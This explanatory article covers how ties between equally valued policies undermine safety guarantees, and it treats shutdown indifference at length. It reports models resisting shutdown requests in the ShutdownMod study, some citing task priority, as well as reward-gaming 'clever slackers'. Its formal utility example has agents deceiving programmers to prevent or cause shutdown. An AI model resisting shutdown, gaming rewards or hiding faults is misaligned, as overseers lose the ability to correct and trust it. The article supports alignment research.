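# How ties between equally valued actions affect the safety of AI systems

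## Why the best choice is often not unique

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as steering a robot through a building or editing files for a programmer. Designers usually give the agent an objective, which is a numerical score for how well things go that the agent should make as high as it can. Several courses of action can earn the same top score, and then something other than the objective determines which one the agent takes. Often the difference is trivial, as when a robot picks up one of two identical screws first. But when one of the tied courses is safe and another is not, proving that the safe course is among the best does not show that the agent will take it.

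### Policies, values and the optimal set

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a *reward*, a number it receives at each step. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it can meet. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, which is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of 4 or 8 has an expected value of 6.

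Decision theorists start from preferences instead, and speak of *utility*: a number for each outcome, higher where the agent prefers the outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility and one that maximises expected reward face the same arithmetic, and "value" can stand for either. (Words like "prefer" and "want" describe a pattern of choices. Nobody needs to suppose that a chess program minds losing.)

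To maximise is to pick a policy whose value no other policy exceeds. In symbols,

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $V(\pi)$ its value. The sign $\in$, "is a member of", is easy to skip over. The expression on its right names a set, the *optimal set*, which contains every policy that reaches the highest value. The highest value is a single number. The policies that reach it may be one, or a dozen, or infinitely many, and a *tie* exists whenever there is more than one.

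Ties can occur even when the objective is well written. In a standard textbook exercise, a gambler repeatedly bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, winning or losing the stake on each toss, and wants to reach $100 before going broke. With $51, the gambler can stake $49, which reaches $100 immediately if it wins, or stake only $1. Both are best moves, with exactly the same chance of success, about 40.3 per cent, if the gambler plays optimally afterwards. The tie does no harm because the objective covers everything this gambler cares about.

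### A robot with two equally good routes

An objective that leaves something out can rate a harmful action as highly as a harmless one. Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns 12 points for bringing a parcel to a ward and loses 1 point for every minute on the way. It has two routes. The quiet route uses a lift. Half the time the lift comes at once and the trip takes one minute, which earns 11 points, and the other half the robot has to wait and the trip takes three minutes, which earns 9. The expected value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 = 10. The service route always takes two minutes, so it is also worth 12 − 2 = 10, but on that route the robot catches a cable and cuts the power to a smoke alarm. The reward depends only on parcels and minutes, so disabling the alarm does not lower it.

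Suppose the designer is worried about fires and checks the robot's behaviour in advance by proving that the quiet route is optimal. The proof is correct, because the quiet route is worth 10 and no route is worth more. But the same proof also works for the service route. If the robot does maximise value, the proof rules out only its taking a slower route worth 8. The robot could take the service route and cut off the alarm on every delivery for a year without contradicting the theorem. The designer has shown that the optimal set contains a safe policy, but not which policy in the set the robot follows.

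There are also more than two optimal policies. A policy may choose by chance, and if the robot takes the quiet route with probability $p$, its expected value is $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$, so every value of $p$ is optimal. Ties in different situations also multiply the number of optimal policies. If the robot serves twenty wards and faces a choice like this on the way to each, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, optimal policies that involve no chance, and exactly one of them spares the alarm every time. The count shows how much of the robot's behavior optimality leaves undetermined, but it doesn't give the probability that the robot will spare the alarm every time, since nothing makes the robot pick evenly among these policies.

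The robot's software must still choose between the tied routes. Suppose it lists the routes alphabetically and takes the first one with the highest value. "Quiet" comes before "service", so the robot takes the quiet route and the alarm keeps working. If a technician renames the quiet route "ward corridor", "service" comes first and the robot starts cutting the alarm's cable, although the routes, rewards and values are the same as before.

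*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) contains a short proof that, on a tie between two actions, no deterministic rule can respect a swap of the actions' labels. Swapping the names of $a$ and $b$ leaves the set $\{a, b\}$ unchanged, so a rule that works from the set alone must return the same label as before. To follow the swap, it would have to return the other one. A deterministic choice must therefore depend on something besides value, such as a name or a position in a list. Flipping a fair coin treats the two labels alike, but then the alarm loses power on half the deliveries.

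Theorists have mostly treated ties as a technical detail. Programmers have to handle them because policy iteration, a standard method for computing an optimal policy, can switch back and forth forever between two equally good policies unless the code guards against it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that optimal policies need not be unique and calls the way ties are broken irrelevant and arbitrary. This is reasonable in a work that evaluates policies by their value, because tied policies are interchangeable by that measure. Ignoring how ties are broken stops being harmless once people care about something the value omits.

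Some safety theory breaks ties with an assumed rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) acknowledges that maximising policies may tie. It puts all possible distributions of outcomes in a numbered list and has the agent choose the tied policy whose distribution comes first. This makes "the" optimal policy well defined, as the paper's mathematics requires. But the order of the list is arbitrary, so the rule can't be used to predict what a real maximiser would do.

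### How ties survive in practice

One might object that exact ties are too fragile to matter. Decision theorists call a tie in an agent's preferences *indifference*. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines an agent as indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other, meaning that it ranks each at least as high as the other. Indifference is fragile because any improvement to one option, however small, produces a strict preference. If the quiet route gains a hundredth of a point, the robot must take it. If rewards were random real numbers, two routes would almost never have equal value.

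People write rewards that count a few things and leave out the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate how an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others. Two policies that differ only in something the designer left out tie exactly, because of how the reward was written rather than by coincidence.

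The best-known example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a robot that is rewarded for moving a box and knocks over a vase because going around it takes longer. This is worse than a tie, because the unsafe route has the higher value. The same would be true in the hospital if the service route saved six seconds. That route would then be worth 10.1, and the only optimal policy would be the one that disables the alarm. The *safety margin* is the value of the best safe policy minus the value of the best unsafe one. It is positive when the safe policy is better, zero when the two are tied, and negative when the unsafe policy is better.

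Real systems seldom maximise exactly, so actions with slightly different values can be effectively tied. If a robot has learned the values of its routes from experience, its estimates may be off by half a point either way, and it can't reliably distinguish a route worth 10 from one worth 10.1. Such near-ties are far more common than exact ties.

### Ties between trained models

Developers of most current AI systems produce the policy by training, rather than by writing it down or computing the best one. A *training run* starts with a model, a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feeds it examples from the *training data* in batches. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The developers then test the model on examples they kept back, which gives the *test score*. Several steps depend on chance, and a number called the *random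 seed* determines their outcomes. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, when developers train an existing model further, the seed mainly controls the order of the batches and the starting values of the parameters. A different seed gives a different model, even when the data and every other setting stay the same.

Many of these models may earn practically the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that such models can still behave very differently outside the test conditions. A training procedure that responds only to performance on data like the training data has no basis for selecting among them, so it returns one arbitrarily. The designer faces the same problem as in the hospital example, because some model with a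 top score may well be safe, but the training run will not necessarily produce it. The robot's tie is between two actions open to one agent, whereas this tie is between whole agents, and the random seed breaks it before anyone switches the system on.

Changing the random seed used in training can change a model's safety-relevant behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on harmless question-and-answer data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about forty requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the models generate answers. The comparison also covers only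 harmfulness and does not establish that the models were equally good at their ordinary task, so it does not demonstrate a tie in the strict sense.

### The shutdown problem

Indifference came into AI safety research through the *shutdown problem*, which is to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem using a shutdown button that programmers can press. Thornley condensed it into the three requirements above, and later work such as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states it in nearly the same way.

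Each part rules out an unsatisfactory solution. Without the demand for competence, a machine that does nothing would qualify. Soares and colleagues point out that without the ban on causing the shutdown instruction, an agent that benefited from being off might do something harmful so that its programmers would press the button.

Simple systems do not resist being shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which does not know that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them. The problem starts with agents that can represent the off switch and act on it. These agents do not need a survival instinct to resist. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. It will make fewer if it is switched off, so any plan that keeps it running scores higher. Adding a few lines of code that halt the agent when someone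 presses the button does not help, because if the agent can edit its own code, its goal gives it a reason to delete those lines.

Soares and colleagues chose the shutdown problem because they wanted a small formal model of *corrigibility*, their term for an agent's cooperation with people who try to correct it, not because they expected to fit real machines with buttons. Shutdown is the bluntest correction, and the instruction has only two values, stop or carry on, which keeps the mathematics manageable. *Human Control* (2023) adds that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off, and that a single decision about shutdown can represent one moment in a longer process in which the system could stop at any time. Thornley has a more practical motive. Making agents always do what people want may prove very hard, and a working shutdown switch would protect people when agents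 fail to do so.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop when asked, by inserting stop requests into 150 recorded work sessions and collecting 63,000 responses from seven models. When the models could check whether a request came from their authorised operator, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in sessions drawn from real developers' work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. Without a way to check, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent.

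Part of that rise is arguably prudence, since a stop request of unknown origin might be an attack. But prudence does not explain every refusal, because 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. About a quarter of all non-compliant responses in those sessions gave the task's priority as the reason. Stated reasons are weak evidence of why a model acts, but taken at face value, these suggest that the model ranked work above stopping, which is a strict preference rather than a tie.

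Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that evidence of this type supports the larger fears. A model's persistence in a harmless chore is a poor guide to what it would do if continuing meant catastrophe, and clearer instructions have made some of the reported resistance disappear. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do great damage might rightly encourage people to stop it. These objections concern how much the problem matters and how far it should extend, and they do not solve the design puzzle.

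Ties arise from the requirement that the agent neither prevent nor cause the instruction. An agent that prefers the button unpressed has a reason to guard it, and one that prefers it pressed has a reason to press it or provoke someone else into pressing it. A natural solution is to make the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent, which deliberately creates a tie. This removes the agent's motive to interfere with the button, but also any motive to leave it alone. If disabling the button doesn't reduce the value the agent can obtain, then disabling it and leaving it alone are both optimal, just as both of the robot's routes are.

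## Some optimal policy is safe, or every optimal policy is safe

The designer of the hospital robot had a *some-optimal guarantee*, a result showing that at least one optimal policy is safe. An *every-optimal guarantee* shows that all optimal policies are safe, and only this lets the designer conclude that a maximising robot will act safely. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary wording, because "the optimal policy leaves the alarm alone" can mean either.

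### The safety margin

Suppose the robot has a finite set of policies to choose from, and someone has sorted them into a safe group $S$ and an unsafe group $U$, with at least one policy in each. In symbols, the safety margin is

$$m = \max_{\pi \in S} V(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in U} V(\pi).$$

Every policy is either safe or unsafe, so the highest value overall, $V^*$, is the larger of these two maxima. If $m$ is positive, the best safe policy has value $V^*$ and every unsafe policy has value at most $V^* - m$, so every optimal policy is safe. If $m$ is zero, both maxima equal $V^*$, so at least one safe policy and at least one unsafe policy are optimal. If $m$ is negative, the best unsafe policy has a higher value than every safe policy, so no optimal policy is safe. The some-optimal guarantee therefore holds exactly when $m \ge 0$ and the every-optimal guarantee exactly when $m > 0$, so they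 differ only when $m = 0$.

Real agents fall short of the maximum. A policy is within $e$ of the optimum if its value is at least $V^* - e$, where $e$ is zero or more. All policies within $e$ of the optimum are safe exactly when $m > e$. If $m > e$, every unsafe policy is worth at most $V^* - m$, which is below $V^* - e$, so none is within $e$ of the optimum. If $m \le e$, the best unsafe policy is worth $V^* - m$ when $m$ is zero or more, and $V^*$ when $m$ is negative. Both values are at least $V^* - e$, so this policy is within $e$ of the optimum and the agent could follow it.

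This gives a usable test. Take again the robot whose estimates may be off by half a point either way, and suppose it picks the route with the highest estimate. The best route's estimate is at least $V^* - 0.5$, so the chosen route's estimate is at least that too, and its true value is at least $V^* - 1$. The errors can add up, so $e$ is 1 rather than 0.5, and the designer needs a margin of more than one point. (Multiplying every reward by ten does not help if the errors grow tenfold as well.)

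The set of policies has to be finite because policies that choose at random can remove the margin. If the service route is worth only 8, the margin is 2, but a robot that takes that route one time in a thousand has an expected value of 9.998, and the value gets arbitrarily close to 10 as the robot takes it less often. If any chance of harm makes a policy unsafe, no positive margin separates the unsafe policies from the optimum. It is more sensible to bound the chance of harm. A policy that takes an unsafe course with probability $q$ loses at least $qm$ on average, so if it is within $e$ of the optimum, $q$ is at most $e/m$. With a margin of 2 and a shortfall of 0.1, the robot cuts the alarm's cable on at most 5 per cent of its trips.

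### Who or what breaks the tie

When $m = 0$, safety depends on the tie-breaking rule. A *favourable* rule picks a safe policy whenever one is optimal, so a some-optimal guarantee is enough. An *adversarial* rule picks an unsafe policy whenever one is optimal, so safety requires an every-optimal guarantee. Safety under an adversarial rule implies safety under every rule, so this case is useful even if no one expects an adversary. A *random* rule breaks each tie by chance, and a *systematic* rule breaks ties by some fixed feature, such as the alphabetical order of the route names.

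A rule that breaks ties at random is likely to make at least one unsafe choice over a long series of ties. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 ties and settles each one safely with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it settles all of them safely is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent, and on average it settles ten unsafely. For a 99 per cent chance of settling all 1,000 safely, the rule could fail only about once in 100,000 ties.

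Suppose instead that one systematic rule settles all 1,000 ties in the same direction, and the designer is 99 per cent sure that the direction is safe. There is then a 99 per cent chance that every tie is settled safely and a 1 per cent chance that none is. That is a much better bet for a single robot. But if a manufacturer sells ten thousand robots with the same software and the direction turns out to be unsafe, all of them will fail.

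Computer scientists drew the same distinction when they studied programs that leave a choice open, such as "take any route of the highest value". Such a program has *angelic* correctness if at least one way of making the open choices gives a correct result, and *demonic* correctness if every way does. If "correct" means "safe" and the open choice is a choice from the optimal set, angelic correctness is the some-optimal guarantee and demonic correctness is the every-optimal guarantee. Demonic correctness is useful in practice because the program stays correct however the choice is eventually made, for example by a compiler that picks whatever runs fastest.

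The same distinction applies to scoring rules for forecasters. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true probability earns the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns a worse one. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance and earns a point for being on the right side of 50 per cent. Reporting 70 is optimal, but so is 51 or 99, since each earns the point whenever it rains. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it guarantees only that honesty is among the best policies. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected penalty for reporting $q$ exceeds the penalty for honesty by $(q - 0.7)^2$, so only the honest report is optimal. However, reporting 69 per cent adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty, so strictness alone gives little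 protection against a slightly careless forecaster.

### When a nudge can break the tie

Game theorists have a defence of assuming that ties break favourably. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses its own best response. Reward design has this form, with the designer as leader and the agent as follower. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) defines the two standard solutions by how the follower breaks ties, which is in the leader's favour in a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a *weak* one. Relying on a guarantee that some optimal policy is safe therefore corresponds to the strong version, and requiring every optimal policy to be safe corresponds to the weak version.

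Theorists often assume the strong version, which looks reckless when the follower is a burglar. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates each night, and a burglar succeeds by choosing the unwatched gate. The owner loses 1 from a burglary at the north gate and 5 from one at the south gate, but the burglar values both equally. If the guard splits the nights evenly, the burglar is indifferent, and the owner's expected loss is 0.5 if the burglar picks north and 2.5 if the burglar picks south. The owner can avoid relying on how the burglar breaks the tie by having the guard watch the south gate on 50.1 per cent of nights. North is then strictly better for the burglar, and the owner's expected loss is 0.501.

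According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), the mathematicians von Stengel and Zamir showed that in most games the leader's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs coincide, and the leader can secure almost the whole optimistic payoff without relying on the follower to break ties in its favor. The leader does this by choosing a strategy slightly to one side of the tie, where the follower strictly prefers the response the leader wants. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* warns that the optimistic assumption can still fail. For example, it can fail when two responses give the follower the same payoff whatever the leader does, because then no small change of strategy can break the tie.

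In reward design, a small bonus can break ties between optimal policies. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that any deterministic optimal policy becomes the only optimal one if the designer adds a bonus $\varepsilon$ to the reward each time the agent takes the action that policy prescribes. Following the policy collects the bonus at every step, so any departure loses it at least once and gains nothing in return. Any positive $\varepsilon$ works. So a designer can always turn a guarantee that some optimal policy is safe into a guarantee that every optimal policy is safe, with almost no loss on the original objective.

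The construction assumes that the designer can identify the safe policy and that the reward software can detect whether the agent is following it. A reward computed only from parcels and minutes cannot include a bonus that depends on an alarm nobody thought to monitor. The bonus also has to be large enough to outweigh errors in the agent's estimates. A bonus of 0.01 for using the quiet route makes that route better by only 0.01. A perfect maximiser would then choose it, but the robot whose estimates are half a point off could still choose another route.

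### Making a chosen set of policies optimal

A designer might not want to single out one safe policy. It seems more natural to list every acceptable policy and let the agent follow any of them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a reward can always express such a list when the listed policies are deterministic and the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends on the current state and action (and possibly the next state) but not on the earlier history. A reward realises the list in the *equal* sense if every listed policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. It realises the list in the *range* sense if every listed policy has a higher value than every unlisted one, even if the listed policies differ in value.

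For some lists of acceptable policies, provably no such reward exists. In the main example, the agent meets two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that take each action exactly once. A robot that passes two fire doors every night and must leave exactly one open faces this problem. It has two acceptable policies, which are to open the first door and shut the second, or to shut the first and open the second.

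Let $x_o$ and $x_s$ be the rewards for opening and shutting the first door, and $y_o$ and $y_s$ those for the second. To make both acceptable policies optimal, the designer needs

$$x_o + y_s = x_s + y_o = V^*.$$

The two unacceptable policies are worth $x_o + y_o$ and $x_s + y_s$, and these sum to $2V^*$. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both must equal it. Making the two safe policies optimal has made the unsafe ones optimal as well. The range sense fails too. For "open, shut" to beat "open, open", shutting the second door must pay more than opening it. For "shut, open" to beat "shut, shut", it must pay less. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the same example to show that a single reward number is sometimes not enough. (In the fire-door case, the designer could also escape by letting the robot's state at the second door record what it did at the first.)

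Another of their examples is closer to everyday safety rules. Suppose at least one of two fire doors must be shut, so three of the four policies are safe. If all three are to have the same value, shutting must earn the same reward as opening at each door. Leaving both open then ties with the safe policies, so valuing all safe policies equally removes the guarantee that every optimal policy is safe. If the designer instead gives one point for each shut door, the safe policies are worth 2, 1 and 1, and the unsafe one is worth 0.

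Abel and colleagues ask for more than safety requires. Every optimal policy is safe as long as the best safe policy beats the best unsafe one, even if other safe policies score badly. In the case where exactly one door must be open, suppose the reward gives one point for opening the first door and one for shutting the second. "Open, shut" is worth 2, the two unsafe policies are worth 1 each, and the other safe policy is worth 0. One safe policy comes last, but the best safe policy still wins by a margin of 1, so every optimal policy is safe. This approach is less flexible, and the designer has to know one safe policy in full. A designer who already knows what the robot should do in every situation has much less use for a robot that works it out from a reward.

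Lists that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each setting of small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some that no reward could express. More lists could be expressed in the range sense than in the equal sense, and fewer could be expressed as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward if there is one and reports failure otherwise. It searches for the reward with the largest gap in value between the acceptable policies and those that differ from them by one action. But the designer must know the environment. They show that a list can be expressible in each of two environments while no single reward works in both.

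### The claim that ties have probability zero

This distinction matters only if exact ties occur, and there is a reasonable argument that they almost never do. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that an agent which rates all outcomes as equal can do anything and still be acting optimally. Ngo considered excluding preferences with too much indifference, but thought any cutoff would be subjective. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner replied that under any continuous distribution over rewards, those with more than one optimal course of events have *measure zero*, meaning that the probability of drawing one at random is zero. Turner granted that this made the exclusion only somewhat less subjective.

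With two routes worth $x$ and $y$, every possible reward is a point in a plane, and the ties lie on the line $x = y$. A line has no area, so a point drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it. In general, two policies that visit the states differently tie only on a flat slice of the space of rewards, and finitely many such slices have no volume. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to study what most reward functions make optimal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) applies a similar argument to environments instead of rewards and concludes that almost every environment has a unique optimal policy.

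Both versions have an exception. For environments, the set where two policies perform equally has measure zero unless they perform equally in every environment. For rewards, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner's 2022 thesis) shows that almost every reward has a unique optimal pattern of visits to states, which is a weaker result than having a unique optimal policy. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches tie under every reward, which is harmless unless an accident puts the agent in that state.

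### The dispute about the vase

A disagreement about a vase shows the error in applying the argument to rewards that somebody designed. Turner and colleagues set out to show that optimal policies tend to keep options open. "Tend" has a technical meaning here, based on all the versions of a reward function that come from shuffling which state earns which reward. Optimal policies tend to take action $a$ over action $b$ if, for every reward function, there are at least as many versions where $a$ is optimal and $b$ is not as versions where $b$ is optimal and $a$ is not. An early version of the paper suggested that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it, because breaking it reduces the available options.

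In an online discussion of that version, a critic objected that for any reward that does not depend on the vase's condition, optimal policies do not avoid breaking it. Turner replied that there are fewer ways for breaking it to be optimal. The critic answered that swapping "broken" and "intact" in every reward turns each reward that is higher for an intact vase into one that is higher for a broken vase, and leaves the rest unchanged, so neither kind is more common. Turner then narrowed the claim to say that most agents will not break the vase *immediately*, since an agent that waits can still break it later. The critic did not accept this either, but the paper now includes the word "immediately".

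How often breaking the vase is optimal depends on how finely the model describes the results. Suppose the robot can leave the vase on the table, put it on a shelf or break it, and each result lasts forever. If the rewards for the three results are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, breaking the vase is best a third of the time. If the model leaves out the shelf, breaking is best half the time. It is also best half the time if the model includes the shelf and distinguishes shards on the floor from shards in the bin.

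This counting leaves the critic's opening objection unanswered, because Turner's claim and the objection are about different rewards. Turner's claim is about most members of a large family, in which nearly every reward depends on whether the vase is broken. The objection is about a reward given for reaching the door, whatever happens to the vase. A designer would probably write that reward, but it has probability zero in the random family. The paper's definitions don't favour sparing the vase here either. They count an action as optimal if *some* optimal policy takes it, so under this reward breaking the vase and sparing it are both optimal, and the case adds nothing to either side of the comparison. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers don't pick reward functions blindly and usually try to specify a good one.

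### Why designed objectives produce ties

People write rewards with few distinct values. Suppose ten policies each pass or fail a test by the toss of a fair coin. There is a unique best policy only if exactly one passes, which has a probability of 10/1024, or about 1 per cent. Otherwise, at least two policies tie for first place. The theorem about continuous distributions doesn't apply here because the scores are not continuous.

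Developers train language models with rewards of this sort. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes models rewarded only for a correct final answer. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so a sound derivation may tie with a shortcut followed by an invented justification. If the reward checks only correctness, a correct response that ignores instructions about format, length or language also ties with one that follows them. Xu calls a model that exploits such gaps a "clever slacker" and treats its behaviour as a rational response to an incomplete reward.

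Omitted features produce ties that remain when the numbers in the reward function change. If the hospital robot gets a reward of $R$ for a parcel and a penalty of $c$ per minute, both routes are worth $R - 2c$, so they tie for any $R$ and $c$, even when these values are drawn from a continuous distribution. A slower lift would break this tie, but some options take the same time. If the corridor is wide enough for the robot to pass the cable on either side, a reward based only on parcels and minutes values both sides equally, however long the trip takes.

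Some designers also create ties on purpose, for example when they try to make an agent indifferent to its own shutdown. A reward learned from people's judgements can leave options unranked if nobody compared them.

### Why near-ties matter as much

Even where the measure-zero argument applies, it shows only that $m$ is not exactly zero. Safety requires $m$ to be positive, and for an imperfect agent $m$ must exceed $e$. If a little random noise is added to the value of each option under a reward that ignores the vase, the tie disappears, but half the time breaking the vase becomes the unique best choice. The comparison with Stackelberg games fails here because the owner of the two gates chose which way to break the tie, whereas nobody chooses the direction of random noise.

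Continuous values also make near-ties common when there are many policies. Suppose each policy's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. With $n$ policies, the probability that the top two are within half a point of each other is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is just under 10 per cent for two policies and 99.4 per cent for a hundred. If the top two are that close and only one is safe, a robot whose policy can fall up to half a point short of the best value may follow either, even though no two values are equal. Real policies are not independent draws, but having more of them generally makes a close runner-up more likely.

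*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) reports a similar result in game theory. It studies followers who may choose any response within a fixed distance of the best one. In most games, the way a perfect follower breaks ties does not affect the leader's payoff, but in some games an approximate follower's choice does, even when the permitted error is small. The standard justification for assuming favourable tie-breaking therefore depends on the follower maximising exactly.

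Xu adds a reason to worry about small errors in the reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If no single reward changes by more than $\eta$, the best achievable value changes by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so values respond smoothly. But Xu shows that wherever two actions tie, arbitrarily small changes to the reward can make either one the only optimal action, and a deterministic policy can jump from one to the other. Randomising evenly between the tied actions does not remove the jump, because half the probability still moves at once. Developers who know which behaviour to favour can use this sensitivity, for instance by adding a small penalty for long answers.

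A margin turns this into a tolerance. The bound of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ also holds for the value of any fixed policy, so the best safe value and the best unsafe value can each move by that much, in opposite directions. The every-optimal guarantee survives as long as

$$m > \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a margin of one point, errors of up to 0.005 in each reward cannot make the unsafe policy better than the safe one. If the margin is zero, even an arbitrarily small error can make the unsafe policy the only optimal one.

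## Agents made indifferent to being shut down

It is hard to make an agent value running and stopping exactly equally, because everything it does changes the value it can expect from running. Soares and colleagues studied this problem in a small formal model, which others have since extended and criticised.

### The model and its five conditions

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, $o$, that reveals which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, $a_2$. A utility function $U(a_1, o, a_2)$ scores the whole sequence. The agent works out which second action would score best after each possible observation, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility.

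An agent's first action can change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. Hiding a fault from its programmers makes a press less likely, and alarming them makes one more likely.

The programmers supply two utility functions. The *normal utility*, $U_N$, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and they keep a shutdown button because they don't trust $U_N$. The *shutdown utility*, $U_S$, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues take $U_S$ as given, though they admit writing one would be difficult. For example, if an agent is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything could keep parts of the agent running for days.

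The task is to combine the two functions into a single $U$ that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
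5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The second and third conditions concern only the agent's incentives, so a utility function can meet them even if the agent's tie-breaking rule leads it to disable the button. The fourth condition requires a positive incentive, so a tie is not enough to meet it.

Soares and colleagues reject subtracting points for tampering, which might seem simpler, because the agent would still gain from tampering and so would have a reason to look for a method that the definition of tampering misses. They compare the penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent with no reason to look for such methods.

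### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose the agent manages a building site and earns a fixed payoff $c$ for shutting down after a press. Ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. The agent could instead hide a fault, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or fake one, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either trick takes effort, which lowers the value to 9 if nobody presses the button.

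Ordinary work is then worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c$, hiding a fault $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$, and faking one $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c$. The best choice depends on $c$:

| Payoff for shutting down | Ordinary work | Hiding a fault | Faking a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

With a payoff of 5, the agent deceives its programmers to stay on, and with a payoff of 12, it deceives them to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an action costs some normal utility and makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to the default whenever the payoff is low enough. If the action makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it whenever the payoff is high enough. For hiding a fault, the condition is

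$$c < v - k - \frac{(1-p)\,k}{d},$$

where $v$ is the value of ordinary work if nobody presses, $k$ is the cost of hiding the fault, $p$ is the usual chance of a press, and $d$ is the amount by which hiding reduces that chance. Here the threshold is $10 - 1 - 0.5/0.4 = 7.75$. The matching threshold for faking a fault is 10.25, and between the two the agent works honestly.

The safe range shrinks as the penalty for interference gets smaller. If either trick carries a penalty of only 0.01, the payoff has to lie between 9.9775 and 10.0025. If there is no penalty, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and then honest work, hiding a fault and faking one all tie at 10.

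Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same balance in an imaginary car factory. The agent earned 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people pressed a button to end petrol production. After that, it lost 2 points for each petrol car. In any step, it could make nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car was worth 1 point after the press, for an earlier press when it was worth 2.5, and for neither when it was worth exactly 2.

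The problem does not depend on these particular utility functions. Thorstad describes a later theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave a button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The remaining possibility is an agent with no preference either way. Such an agent is either indifferent or has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that would remain even if either option were slightly improved.

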